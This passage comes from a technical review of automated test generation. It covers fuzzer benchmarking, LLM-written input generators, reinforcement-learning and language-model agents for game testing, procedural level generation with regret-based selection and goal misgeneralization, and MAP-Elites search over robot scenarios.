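Fuzzers are random, so running two of them once each is a poor way to compare them. If a bug has an even chance of turning up in a 24-hour run, two identical fuzzers run once each will differ half the time in whether they find it. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in all of them. Many papers relied on too few runs, or counted crashes as though each had a separate cause. Klees and colleagues recommended repeated 24-hour runs, statistical tests, and test programs with known bugs.

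*Magma*, by Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), is a benchmark for fuzzers. It puts real bugs that developers had already fixed back into recent versions of the programs. A check beside each bug records when an input reaches the faulty code and when it triggers the bug. Experimenters can therefore count separate bugs and see which ones a fuzzer missed.

Many comparisons use code coverage instead, because it is easy to measure even when no fuzzer finds a bug. Two well-known studies seem to disagree about whether this is sensible. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and counted the small artificial faults each suite detected. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and detected faults was only low to moderate. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based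 Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours and found a very strong correlation between coverage and bugs.

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of tests. A larger suite usually covers more code and finds more faults, even if the extra tests are random. Inozemtseva and Holmes removed this effect by comparing suites of equal size, while a fuzzing campaign keeps adding inputs, so coverage and the number of faults found rise together. The faults also differed, since Inozemtseva and Holmes used artificial faults that the tests' own checks had to detect, while the fuzzers looked for real bugs.

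Despite the strong correlation, Böhme and colleagues found that the fuzzers' rankings by coverage and by bugs found did not agree well. This makes the two results easier to reconcile. Coverage is a reasonable sign that a campaign is making progress, but a poor way to choose between two good fuzzers. To expose a fault, a test must reach the faulty code with values that make it go wrong, and the oracle must detect the error.

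### Language models that write generators

A language model could write the test inputs itself, but it may need several seconds for each one, and AFL++ can run thousands of inputs in that time. Lu and colleagues therefore run the model as a separate service. AFL++ uses a mutation from the model when one is ready and otherwise continues with its own. Even so, the researchers report that slow responses and low throughput remain key obstacles.

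Another obstacle is repetition. In *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that model outputs were often predictable. When they asked for 100 programs that would generate JPEG images "as diverse as possible", many of the resulting images were repeats, and changing the temperature didn't help enough. These findings come from preliminary trials, for which they give no figures. Their main experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

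G2Fuzz gives the language model smaller tasks. The user names a file format, such as TIFF. The model lists features that such files can have, then writes a short Python program for each one to generate a file with that feature. Because the model tends to list around ten features and leave out the rare ones, G2Fuzz shows it the list so far and asks for missing features. AFL++ then mutates the resulting files byte by byte. If AFL++ stops reaching new code, the model combines features or imitates an earlier change that worked. A day of fuzzing costs less than $0.20 with GPT-3.5 and less than $13 with GPT-4.

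Zhang and colleagues compared G2Fuzz with four configurations of AFL++ on ten programs. With GPT-4, G2Fuzz reached 59,642 branches in total, against 44,205 for the best configuration, and found 143 distinct crashes against 111. These totals depend heavily on a few programs. Nearly four fifths of the extra coverage came from the video tool ffmpeg, and 24 of the 32 extra crashes came from pdftotext, which extracts text from PDF files. On pdftotext, one configuration of AFL++ reached 42% more branches than G2Fuzz but found 28 crashes to G2Fuzz's 49, so ranking the two by coverage would again have favored the tool that found fewer crashes.

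G2Fuzz's lead was much smaller on the known bugs in the Magma benchmark. It matched the best competing fuzzer on four of six programs and found one more bug in each of the other two. But when Zhang and colleagues tested the latest versions of real programs, G2Fuzz found ten bugs, compared with five for the best competing fuzzer.

The method is limited by the Python libraries that the model can call. Using ZIP archives, the competing fuzzer Fuzztruction found eight bugs in 7zip and G2Fuzz found six. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited functions of Python's ZIP libraries. A model that writes scenes for a kitchen simulator would be similarly limited to the objects and fixtures that the simulator provides.

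### Separate search populations

Compilers are hard to test because each test input is itself a program. Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos (2026), in *FUNFUZZ*, used a language model to write these programs and tried to keep it from repeating the same few kinds. They split the search into five populations, called islands, and gave each its own instruction, such as to concentrate on memory allocation or error handling. They scored each new program by how many lines of compiler code it exercised that no earlier program on its island had. Higher-scoring programs were more likely to go into the next prompt as starting points. Every three hours, the weaker islands dropped the lowest-scoring 30% of their programs and received some from the stronger islands.

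They ran the tool, FunFuzz, on the compilers GCC and Clang for 24 hours, three times per setting. One baseline was Fuzz4All, which used the same model but starts from a single prompt. The other was Kitten, which mutates programs from a curated collection without a language model. In an extra variant, FunFuzz could start from Kitten's collection. The results for the language C were:

| Fuzzer | GCC: lines covered | GCC: distinct failures | Clang: lines covered | Clang: distinct failures |
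|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzz4All | 292,872 | 5 | 597,822 | 14 |
| Kitten | 316,900 | 9 | 620,312 | 26 |
| FunFuzz | 329,905 | 14 | 634,091 | 24 |
| FunFuzz with Kitten's collection | 372,275 | 34 | 653,402 | 52 |

On GCC, the fuzzers ranked in the same order by coverage and by failures found. On Clang, FunFuzz covered more lines than Kitten but found two fewer failures, a difference too small to show which is better. The largest gain that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues report for C is 27.1% more coverage than Fuzz4All, but the FunFuzz variant that achieved it started with Kitten's collection and also ran about twice as many programs. Starting from nothing, FunFuzz covered 12.7% more than Fuzz4All on GCC, and nearly all of this gain remained when both tools ran the same number of programs.

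Some evidence also suggests that the separate starting points matter. After three hours on GCC, islands that started with different instructions had covered 11% more lines than islands that all started with the same one. Running five independent copies of Fuzz4All produced about as many C programs as running a single copy, but covered 12% fewer lines of GCC. For C++, five copies covered more lines than one, but they also generated twice as many programs.

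Coverage was lower with ten or twenty islands than with five, because the model could write only a limited number of programs a day and each island got fewer of them. Partition testing has the same trade-off when a tester divides a fixed budget among too many cells.

FunFuzz found 119 distinct failures across all its campaigns, and compiler developers had confirmed 80 of them by the time of writing. The oracle detected only crashes and internal errors, so a test passed if the compiler silently translated a program wrongly.

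### A model that drifts towards Python

Mojo is a new programming language for AI work that looks like Python and can call Python's libraries. General models have seen little Mojo code, so Huang, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *LLMs are All You Need?*, fine-tuned the open model LLAMA2 13B on about 300 bug reports and 1,500 samples of Mojo syntax and documentation. They call the setting "zero-shot", though that term usually means the model gets no examples. Their tool, MojoFuzzer, scores each test program by its complexity and its number of library calls. It changes high-scoring programs directly, but for low-scoring ones it changes the prompt and has the model write a new program.

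MojoFuzzer's tests called 77.3% of the functions in Mojo's official library. Among the baselines, MojoCoder (another model trained on Mojo) called 68.2%, Fuzz4All 37.8%, GPT-4o 25.6% and the fuzzer TitanFuzz 17.2%. Much of this gap probably reflects knowledge of the language rather than better searching. About 98% of MojoFuzzer's programs were valid and not duplicates, compared with about 25% of GPT-4o's. MojoFuzzer found 13 bugs, of which Mojo's developers confirmed and fixed nine.

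One of these bugs shows that a test can cover a function without exposing a bug in it. The function `random_si64` should return a random whole number from a given range, but it returned the same number every time. A single call is enough to count the function as covered, but the bug only becomes visible when someone compares the results of several calls.

Huang and colleagues also noticed that the test programs kept importing Python and calling its libraries. They suspected that their prompts and training data had overemphasized the connection between Mojo and Python, so they reduced that emphasis. The Python-heavy tests did expose a real bug, a failure when Mojo code printed or added arrays from the Python library numpy. But the model's tendency to use Python had concentrated the tests on that part of Mojo without anyone deciding to, which changed the faults they were likely to expose.

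### Tests that miss human mistakes

A model's tendencies can also affect which mistakes its tests catch. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took programming solutions that language models had written and that had passed the tests in the benchmark LiveCodeBench, and submitted them to LeetCode, a website with its own tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. LiveCodeBench uses a language model to help produce its tests, but this result alone doesn't show that the model caused the tests to miss these errors, since any weak set of tests would miss errors.

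Tests produced mainly with language models missed bugs in human-written code much more often than bugs in model-written code. When Ma and colleagues mapped the errors by similarity, the models' errors formed tight clusters, while people's errors were widely scattered. Models also did much better on tests they had written themselves than on official ones. A model that misses a special case when writing a solution may well miss it again when writing the test.

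To measure this on a larger scale, they collected 1,840 programming competition problems, with an average of 37 wrong human submissions per problem. They compared ways of writing 50 tests for each problem. On problems from the site AtCoder, tests written entirely by a model caught every known wrong solution for only 11.3% of problems. When the model wrote only a generator of random inputs and a correct solution supplied the expected outputs, the share rose to 23.4%. Simple hints from human solutions, such as boundary values, raised the two figures to 15.1% and 28.0%.

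Their own method, SAGA, gives the model both correct and incorrect human solutions to analyse before it writes the generator. It caught 90.6% of the wrong solutions, and all of them for 32.6% of the problems. The misses must be concentrated in certain problems, because if SAGA had missed each wrong solution independently with the same probability, it would have caught all 37 for only about 3% of problems.

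Adding more random tests helped less and less, and the detection rate levelled off below 100%. Ma and colleagues explain this by correlation between tests. If one test exposes an error with average probability *p*, and ρ is the average correlation between the tests' results, they estimate a ceiling of

$$1-(1-p)^{1/\rho}$$

With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the ceiling would be 88%, no matter how many tests the generator adds.

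The earlier formula for independent tests has no such ceiling because it describes one faulty program and assumes that the generator can produce an input that exposes the fault. The ceiling applies to the average detection rate over many faulty programs. If 12% of them fail only on inputs that the generator never produces, the average levels off at 88%, even with independent draws.

### From known faults to unknown ones

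Experiments with known faults let researchers see which faults a generator misses. In ordinary testing, they cannot tell whether a generator that finds nothing missed a fault or had none to find. With planted or restored faults, researchers can also give two generators the same task and measure which is faster.

It is hard to estimate from a benchmark of known faults how many faults are still hidden in a program, because a fault usually becomes known when an earlier test or user runs into it. A program might have 50 faults that each appear in one input out of a thousand, and 50 that each appear in one out of ten billion. Earlier testing will have found mostly the common ones, so a benchmark built from its results will contain mostly those. A new fuzzer could find every fault in the benchmark and still miss half of the faults in the program. Ma and colleagues' collection has a similar bias.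 It consists of solutions that a competition website had rejected, so it leaves out wrong solutions that passed the website's tests.

Artificial faults avoid this bias because the experimenter chooses where to put them, but the result then depends on how closely they resemble real mistakes. A small change to one line of code may imitate a typing error fairly well, and a programmer's misunderstanding of the task much less well. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a VLA, since its faults lie in learned connections and not in separate lines that someone could alter.

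Tests of current software avoid artificial faults, but they give only a minimum count of the failures present. FunFuzz found 14 distinct failures in GCC when it started from nothing and 34 when it started from Kitten's collection. The first set of runs therefore missed at least 20 failures that the same tool could find from a different starting point, and the number that both sets missed is unknown.

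## Experiments and commercial trials in game testing

Many faults in a game appear only after a long series of moves. If a door fails to open at the end of a quest, nobody will notice until somebody gets that far. In this respect games are more like robots than compilers are, since a compiler takes one input and returns one output. Some companies have let researchers try their methods on games that were on sale or close to release.

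The term "automated game testing" covers two methods that people often confuse. In one, the game stays fixed and an artificial player looks for faults in it. In the other, a generator makes new levels, either to check the levels or to find out where a player fails. Level generation is closer to robot testing because each level is a new scenario. But an artificial player's choices also determine which situations arise in a game, so a player that tries only a narrow range of actions can miss faults, as a skewed generator can.

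### Players that win and players that explore

In *Wuji* (2019), Zheng, Xie and colleagues made an early attempt at automated testing of commercial games. They analysed 1,349 real bugs from four commercial products and derived four test oracles from them. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) lists the bugs Wuji looks for as crashes, stuck players, logical errors and game balance problems.

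Wuji trains its players by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network plays the game many times and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high reward. It combines this with an evolutionary search that scores players both on winning and on how much of the game they explore. If player A wins 90% of its fights and has seen 200 game states, while player B wins 20% and has seen 900, the search can keep both because neither is better on both scores. It would drop a player that wins 15% and has seen 700 states, because B is better on both. The combination makes sense because weak players never reach the later parts of a game, and strong players tend to skip whatever doesn't help them win.

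Wuji found three previously unknown bugs in two commercial games. The developers confirmed all three, a useful but modest result. According to *Agents in the Sandbox* (2025), Wuji works only in predefined game areas and with a narrow range of actions. Zhao, Tang and colleagues, who developed the playtesting tool LIT, object that tools of this kind require a lot of manual effort and machine learning expertise.

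In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) at the game company Electronic Arts (EA) recorded how a reward for reaching goals changed where agents went. The agents earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away from it. Early in training, they were spread evenly over the map, but by the end nearly all of them followed a near-optimal path.

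The reward explains the change, because an agent loses as much reward on the way to a distant corner as it gains on the way back, and the trip delays reaching the goal. Training makes such trips rarer, so if the floor in that corner has a hole, a fully trained agent will probably never fall through it. The same reward works well for teaching agents to find faults that help a player win. Bergdahl and colleagues had removed the collision surface from one wall, and the agents soon learned to walk through it. A scripted player that followed a navigation mesh, a prepared map of walkable surfaces, went around the wall every time.

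### How a curiosity reward works

To get wider coverage, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, dropped the goal and rewarded agents only for novelty. They kept a list of visited points, and at each observation the program did the following:

1. It measured the distance from the agent's position to the nearest point on the list.
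2. If that distance was more than five metres, it added the position as a new point with a visit count of one.
3. Otherwise it raised the nearest point's count by one.
4. It paid the agent a reward that depended on the count *N* of that point:

$$R = 0.5\left(1-\frac{N}{500}\right)$$

The first visit to a point earned a reward of 0.499, the 250th earned 0.25 and the 500th earned nothing, which gave the agents a reason to explore elsewhere. The agents also restarted from previously visited points, with a preference for rarely visited ones, so they didn't have to cross the whole map each time.

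Gordillo and colleagues ran 320 curiosity-driven agents on a map they had built, 500 metres square, with climbable walls, lifts and sequences of jumps. After about 24 hours the agents had covered 90% of the estimated 25,000 reachable points. Agents that moved at random under the same restart rule reached only the easily accessible areas. The curiosity-driven agents found every place the researchers had designed to trap players, as well as some unplanned faults. In one, an agent wedged itself between two objects and the physics engine threw it into the sky. In another, the slope of a wall let agents climb to a platform meant to be reached only by lift.

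This reward depends only on position, so an agent that returns to a locked door with the key earns no more than one that returns without it. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, instead based novelty on the state of doors and buttons. Their tool, cMarlTest, compares each observation with the most similar one in memory using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If an agent sees "door 1 open, button 2 pressed, door 3 closed" and the nearest memory differs only in the button, the sets share two of four distinct items, so the similarity is 0.5. An exact repeat has a similarity of 1, and the reward increases as similarity decreases.

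cMarlTest also uses two agents. One acts, while the other only observes and passes on what it sees. This helps when a button opens a door in another room, where the agent that pressed the button can't see the effect. Ferdous and colleagues compared the pair with a single agent in the maze game Lab Recruits, using ten runs per level. The pair reached significantly more door and button states in nine of the 12 levels with results, and usually took less time. In the largest levels, however, coverage peaked at around 55%.

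Even full coverage on this measure would leave a lot untested. One of their levels has three doors and four buttons, each with two states, which makes 14 states to cover but 2^7 = 128 combinations. A tester could see all 14 without ever having door 1 open while door 2 is closed. Ferdous and colleagues also measured coverage rather than bugs, and they leave detecting erratic behaviour to future work. *CA2* (2026) observes that research on game testing has largely focused on covering states. Its own agents also receive information about the call stack, the chain of functions the program is running at a given moment.

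### Twenty ways to score, or two

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues tested the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a pre-release version of EA's ice hockey game NHL 26. A goalkeeper that lets in the same simple shot every time spoils the game, so human testers look for such exploits whenever the developers change the goalkeeper's behaviour. Fuchs and colleagues trained an attacker that used the same controls as a human player, and they limited how quickly it could act.

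They first trained it 20 times from different random starting points. Nine runs ended with a snapshot from the left of the goal and 11 with a backhand from the right. Neither strategy appeared only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that another run would find a new strategy is zero. That is reasonable for runs of this kind, since each one searches for the best strategy and there were two clear favourites, but it would have been badly wrong as an estimate of how many exploits remained in the game.

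Their method, RAID, also trains one attacker after another, but gives no reward for repeating an earlier discovery. After each training run, RAID records the most common shot type and the average position over 100 goals. Later attackers get no reward for goals with the same shot type from within two metres of that position. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one computer and produced ten strategies, including the two favourites. A 30-round experiment took 48 hours, and 19 of its attackers learned a strategy that scored at least 10% of the time. Only three of these came from the last 11 rounds.

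When Fuchs and colleagues showed their first results to the development team, six strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The researchers had used an outdated version of the game that still contained these exploits. This is good evidence that RAID can find the kinds of exploits people find, but without the total number of known exploits, nobody can calculate what share it missed. A person still has to decide which strategies are exploits and which are good hockey tactics.

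The two-metre rule also caused problems. Some agents scored without shooting, and the program at first did not record these goals because it stored a strategy only when an agent took a shot. Another agent shot from two different places depending on where it started. Its average shooting position lay between the two, so about a third of its shots fell outside the circle, and later agents could still earn rewards for copying those shots. Testers have to define diversity before they see the exploits, and an unexpected exploit may not fit their definition.

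Repeating the search doesn't prove that a repair worked, since two experiments with different random seeds found partly different strategies. If a search has a hypothetical 70% chance of finding a given exploit, the next search will miss it 30% of the time even if the repair did nothing. Fuchs and colleagues therefore advise testers to imitate the old strategy by hand after a repair.

### A language model as playtester

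A reinforcement learning agent has to train on millions of moves in each new game. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) avoid this training by using an existing language model. Their agent, Buddy, plays Dogwood, an unpublished role-playing game that they built at Riot Games. Because nobody had written about Dogwood online, the model couldn't have read a walkthrough during its training, as it could have for Minecraft or Pokémon.

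Buddy receives structured information about its surroundings and gives commands such as "talk to this character", which other software turns into movements. After each command it is told whether the action worked, and it can request a screenshot when it gets stuck. In runs that skipped the fights, it completed the main quest with no instruction except to win the game. It played for more than 45 minutes, at a median cost of $0.69 per run.

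The language model also serves as an oracle. When something seems wrong, Buddy files a ticket describing the expected and observed behaviour. This could help with faults that simple rules miss. *Multi-Label Perceptual Bug Detection in Video Games using Deep Learning* (2026) describes Wuji as rule-based and unable to detect high-level perceptual and behavioural bugs. Butt, Sherin and colleagues (2023) sorted game bugs into 63 categories in *Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs* and found only one testing approach aimed at sound. Buddy is probably less likely to find the kind of fault that the curious agents at EA found, because a player moved to a destination by command rarely gets stuck between rocks on the way.

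Once Buddy has completed a quest, another model turns the record of that run into a script that can replay the solution in later versions of the game without a language model, which makes repeated checks cheap. But the script doesn't explore, so it checks whether one known route still works and will seldom find problems elsewhere.

Testers can vary Buddy's routes by giving it a personality, such as telling it to attack many characters, avoid combat or collect gold. Maniar and Banatt report that these simple changes produced very different routes, including different side quests in two completed games. Unlike a curiosity reward, this method doesn't measure what earlier runs left out, so the variety of routes depends on the personalities testers think of.

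### Reading a level generator's output

All these players searched games with fixed levels. When the levels vary, testers need to know what the generator tends to make. Many generators use search, scoring levels and altering the best ones. One problem in *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues, 2025) requires a fully connected maze with a path of at least 28 tiles. Each maze gets a score for how close it comes to meeting these requirements, so the search can still build on a maze with a path of 20 tiles.

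A generator that optimizes only for quality can produce the same level many times. Khalifa and colleagues give the example of 100 generated games that are all about pushing blocks and differ only in the names of their objects. Quality diversity algorithms such as MAP-Elites avoid this with their grid of features.

Expressive range analysis, which Smith and Whitehead introduced in 2010, uses a similar grid to describe the output of any generator. The analyst picks two measures that a program can calculate for every level, generates a large set of levels, and plots how many fall into each cell. For a platform game, the measures might be how flat a level is and how forgiving it is. Dense areas show what the generator usually makes, and empty areas show what it makes rarely or never.

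An empty area can have several causes. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) shows a grid for Super Mario Bros. in which some cells are empty because the features depend on each other. For example, a player can't kill an enemy without jumping, so no level can require the kill but not the jump. Other cells are empty because the generator's rules exclude them, or because such levels are rare and the sample was too small.

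The choice of metrics can also hide a gap completely. Suppose a generator varies the terrain and the number of enemies widely but always puts a coin at the right-hand end of the level. With ten classes for each metric, a plot of terrain against enemies could fill all 100 cells, while a plot of the same levels by terrain and coin position could fill at most ten.

In *The Right Variety*, Withington and Tokarchuk (2023) found that researchers seldom justify their choice of metrics, and that many reuse the pair from 2010 in games it wasn't designed for. There are many pairs to choose from, since even 18 metrics form 153. Withington and Tokarchuk suggest favouring pairs for which playable levels are spread evenly across the plot, the two metrics are nearly uncorrelated, and levels that differ on the plot also differ on other metrics. These conditions help to avoid a misleading picture of variety,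 but they don't identify which metric matters to a particular agent. A tester would have to suspect that the coin's position affects the player before thinking to plot it.

### Filling the empty areas

In *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2025) chose a cell and generated a level for it, instead of sampling levels and hoping they would spread out. They cut levels of Super Mario Bros. into 2,302 segments of 20 by 14 tiles. In each segment, they counted the tiles that weren't background (density) and the tiles with enemies or hazards (difficulty). They then used a constraint solver, a program that looks for an arrangement satisfying a list of exact conditions, to generate levels that matched the chosen cell's two counts and used only local tile patterns from the original levels.

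They gave each of three pattern rules 12 hours and stopped any single attempt after 15 minutes:

| Pattern rule | Attempts | Levels made | Failed | Out of time | Average time per level made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ("ring") | 200 | 177 | 2 | 21 | 150 seconds |
| Medium ("block2") | 294 | 282 | 2 | 10 | 8.4 seconds |
| Loose ("nbr-plus") | 315 | 313 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 second |

This makes empty cells easier to interpret. A solver can prove that no level satisfies the conditions, which random sampling cannot do, and it returns a different result when it runs out of time. With the loose rule, the solver never ran out of time, so the few cells that stayed empty were probably impossible to fill under that rule.

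The chosen cells covered far more of the grid than random generation did with the same solver. The random levels from the three rules also fell into quite different areas, although all three rules came from the same original levels. A tester who used only one rule would have had no sign of the other areas. But looser rules allow stranger levels, and when Bazzaz and Cooper used the loosest rule without target counts, they had difficulty producing levels that were both playable and interesting. A wider range may therefore include many levels that no player would encounter.

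### Checking levels while the player runs

An endless runner is a game in which the player keeps moving forward and the program builds the track just ahead, so nobody can inspect the levels beforehand. Kar (2026), in *Runtime Evaluation of Procedural Content Generation in an Endless Runner Game*, added two inspectors that travel ahead of the player. One flies along the corridor and checks its geometry by projecting lines to see what they hit and testing whether box-shaped regions overlap any obstacle. The other moves along the ground and checks whether the game's navigation system can find a path through. If the flying inspector finds a blockage, it can remove the obstacle before the player arrives, and the game records the settings that produced the blockage.

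Kar expects the two inspectors to detect different faults, because a gap can be wide enough geometrically and still be missing from the navigation map. Kar proposes measuring the difference by the Jaccard overlap between the two lists of obstacles. Neither inspector plays the game as a person would, so a track that passes both checks could still be too fast for human reactions.

Kar's generator also shows how validity rules limit a scenario distribution. The program divides each piece of track into cells across its width, and an object in one cell blocks the neighbouring ones. With 20 cells, at most ten can hold objects, and keeping a lane free for the player lowers that limit further. Above some point, raising the density setting adds no objects, so here too the setting alone would mislead a tester.

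### Language models as level designers

Language models can also write levels if each tile is represented by a character. In *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) class MarioGPT, a 2023 system, as one that proposes level content. Its developers further trained GPT-2, a small language model, on levels of Super Mario Bros. and let users request features such as many pipes. To vary the levels, they added novelty search, which keeps new levels whose predicted player paths differ from those of levels already in the collection.

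In *Level Generation Through Large Language Models*, Todd, Earle and colleagues (2023) used language models to generate levels for the block-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They checked whether the levels were solvable and how much they differed from the training levels and from each other. The results depended heavily on how many levels the model had seen in training. These were older models with extra training on one game, so the results are weak evidence of what a current general model would write when simply asked for a level.

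A fair comparison would put levels from language models and from older generators on the same grid. The benchmark by Khalifa and colleagues could serve this purpose, and they call such comparisons crucial, but their own experiments used only a random generator and two evolutionary ones. Distance between tile patterns would also be an incomplete measure for a tester, because a model could write a thousand quite different levels and still put the coin at the end of every one.

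### Choosing levels by regret

A generator can also use the player's results to choose levels. If it looked for the lowest scores, it would soon produce nothing but levels with the exit behind a solid wall, because every player scores zero on them.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoided this by using regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the agent's score. If *V*(π, θ) is the average score of agent π on level θ, then

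$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)$$

The following scores are invented:

| Level | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight corridor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Exit behind a solid wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One narrow jump | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Exit reached by a long detour | 6 | 1 | 5 |

A generator searching for high regret rather than low scores selects the level with the detour instead of the one with the sealed exit. In minimax regret training, the generator searches for the level with the greatest regret, and the agent learns to minimize that regret. Impossible levels are excluded without a separate validity check because even a perfect player could score no better than the agent on them, so their regret is zero.

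The best achievable score is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent and estimated regret as the difference between the two agents' scores. This works only if the second agent succeeds where the first one fails. If neither finds the detour, the estimated regret is zero and the level looks impossible. Regret can also stay high when there is nothing useful to learn. For example, if the exit is behind one of two identical doors and the agent has time to try only one, a player who knows the level always chooses correctly, but one who sees only the doors has to guess. The generator may keep returning to such levels.

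Regret is especially useful for finding agents that have learned the wrong goal. CoinRun is a platform game with generated levels in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent could still jump over gaps and avoid enemies, so its skills had carried over to the new levels, but it behaved as though its goal was to reach the end.

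CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with generated levels. Luo and colleagues explain that Procgen tests agents on new levels to check whether they have merely memorised their training levels. If the new levels came from the same generator, that test wouldn't have shown that the CoinRun agent had learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin. The coin would have been at the end of the new levels too, so the agent would have passed any number of them. Langosco and colleagues found that the mistake became rarer as they added training levels with the coin in random places.

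A few levels where the coin is not at the end may have little effect on ordinary training, which maximises the average score. Suppose one level in a thousand is like this, and an agent that always runs to the end scores ten on the ordinary levels and zero on that one. Its average is 9.99, compared with 10 for an agent that goes for the coin, so training only weakly favours the second agent. But the first agent's regret on the rare level, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is ten, the largest possible. A generator that selects levels for high regret will therefore concentrate on such levels.

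Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved this formally in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their setting, an agent with a nearly optimal average score can still pursue the wrong goal, but not if its maximum regret is close to the smallest possible. In their experiments with generated grid worlds, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong goal. Agents trained with regret-based methods were more robust, although these methods didn't always find the policy the theory predicts. The protection also requires a generator that can move the coin, because otherwise both agents have zero regret on every level it makes.

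### Commercial games and laboratory games

As in ordinary software, planted faults let researchers check what a method misses. Gordillo and colleagues knew where they had put the places that trap players, so they could confirm that their agents had found all of them. Bazzaz and Cooper could run three generators under equal conditions, and Langosco and colleagues could move a single coin while keeping everything else the same. The hockey trial does not allow such a controlled comparison.

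However, people can plant only the bugs they can imagine. In *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022), which collected practitioners' opinions of academic methods, one respondent objected, "You don't want to find the bugs you already know about". Commercial games contain faults that arose from ordinary development. The goals without a shot in NHL 26 were so unexpected that Fuchs and colleagues' own software failed to record them, and they probably could not have planted such a fault. Unlike a laboratory game, a commercial game also allows a method to be compared with the company's testers, and its developers can say whether a finding is worth fixing.

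A commercial trial also shows whether a method fits a studio's work, where the game changes constantly and the testers may know nothing about reinforcement learning. Fuchs and colleagues defined diversity in metres and shot types so that testers without that knowledge could adjust it. Another respondent in the 2022 study saw the greatest value in a basic automatic check of each new version for obvious bugs that block progress.

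Outsiders can rarely repeat a commercial trial. Fuchs and colleagues, for example, don't reveal which strategies count as exploits, because players could use them. Companies may also be more willing to publish trials that went well. Three confirmed bugs or six matching exploits therefore show what these methods can do in a real game, but not how often studios that try them find anything.

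## Search experiments on simulated robots

Wang and colleagues needed 27 seconds per run for VLATest, a rate at which one processor completes 3,200 robot rollouts in a day. AFL++ can run about that many program inputs in a second. VLATest drew its scenes at random, regardless of earlier results, which makes it the natural baseline for later work. Most of the newer studies use each result to decide which scene to run next, and several also try to avoid returning the same failure hundreds of times.

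### MAP-Elites on a small grid

MAP-Elites is a popular algorithm for quality diversity search. The tester chooses a score to maximize and a few features in which the scenes should differ, and the program divides those features into a grid of cells. It then works as follows:

1. It draws a few random scenes, runs them, and puts each one in the cell that matches its features.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random, copies the scene in it, and changes the copy slightly.
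3. It runs the copy and works out its score and its cell.
4. If that cell is empty or holds a scene with a lower score, the copy takes the cell. Otherwise the program discards the copy. Then it returns to step 2.

Suppose the score is the time a kitchen robot needs to grasp a mug, with a limit of 60 seconds, and the features are the light and the gap between the mug and the nearest object. With invented times, the grid might look like this after three random scenes and four copies:

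| Gap | Dim | Medium | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 cm | 60 | 31 | – |
| 10 to 20 cm | – | 18 | 12, then 15 |
| 20 to 30 cm | – | – | 9 |

The random scenes took 18, 12 and 9 seconds. The program copied the 18-second scene and moved the mug closer to a jar. The copy landed in an empty cell and took 31 seconds, so the program kept it. It then copied that scene and dimmed the lamp, and the robot ran out of time. A copy of the 12-second scene took 15 seconds and replaced the original. A copy of the 9-second scene landed in the same cell as the 15-second scene but took 11 seconds, so the program discarded it. The sum of the scores in the grid, which researchers call the QD score, rose from 39 to 133.

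The failure was two small changes away from an ordinary scene. Researchers call the intermediate scenes "stepping stones". Here the narrow gap alone slowed the robot down, so a search for the highest score might have found the failure too. If the gap had made no difference until the room was dark, MAP-Elites would still have kept the scene with the gap because its cell was empty. A search for the highest score could have discarded that scene because it scored no higher than the ordinary one.

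### A joystick and two bottles

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, applied MAP-Elites to failures that involve both a robot and a person. In the task, a simulated person steers a robot arm towards one of two bottles with a joystick, and the arm predicts which bottle the person wants and helps to reach it. Each scenario specified the positions of the bottles and five sideways errors in the person's path, each of up to five centimetres. The score was the time the arm took to reach the right bottle, up to ten seconds. One grid divided the distance between the bottles into 25 ranges and the combined size of the errors into 100.

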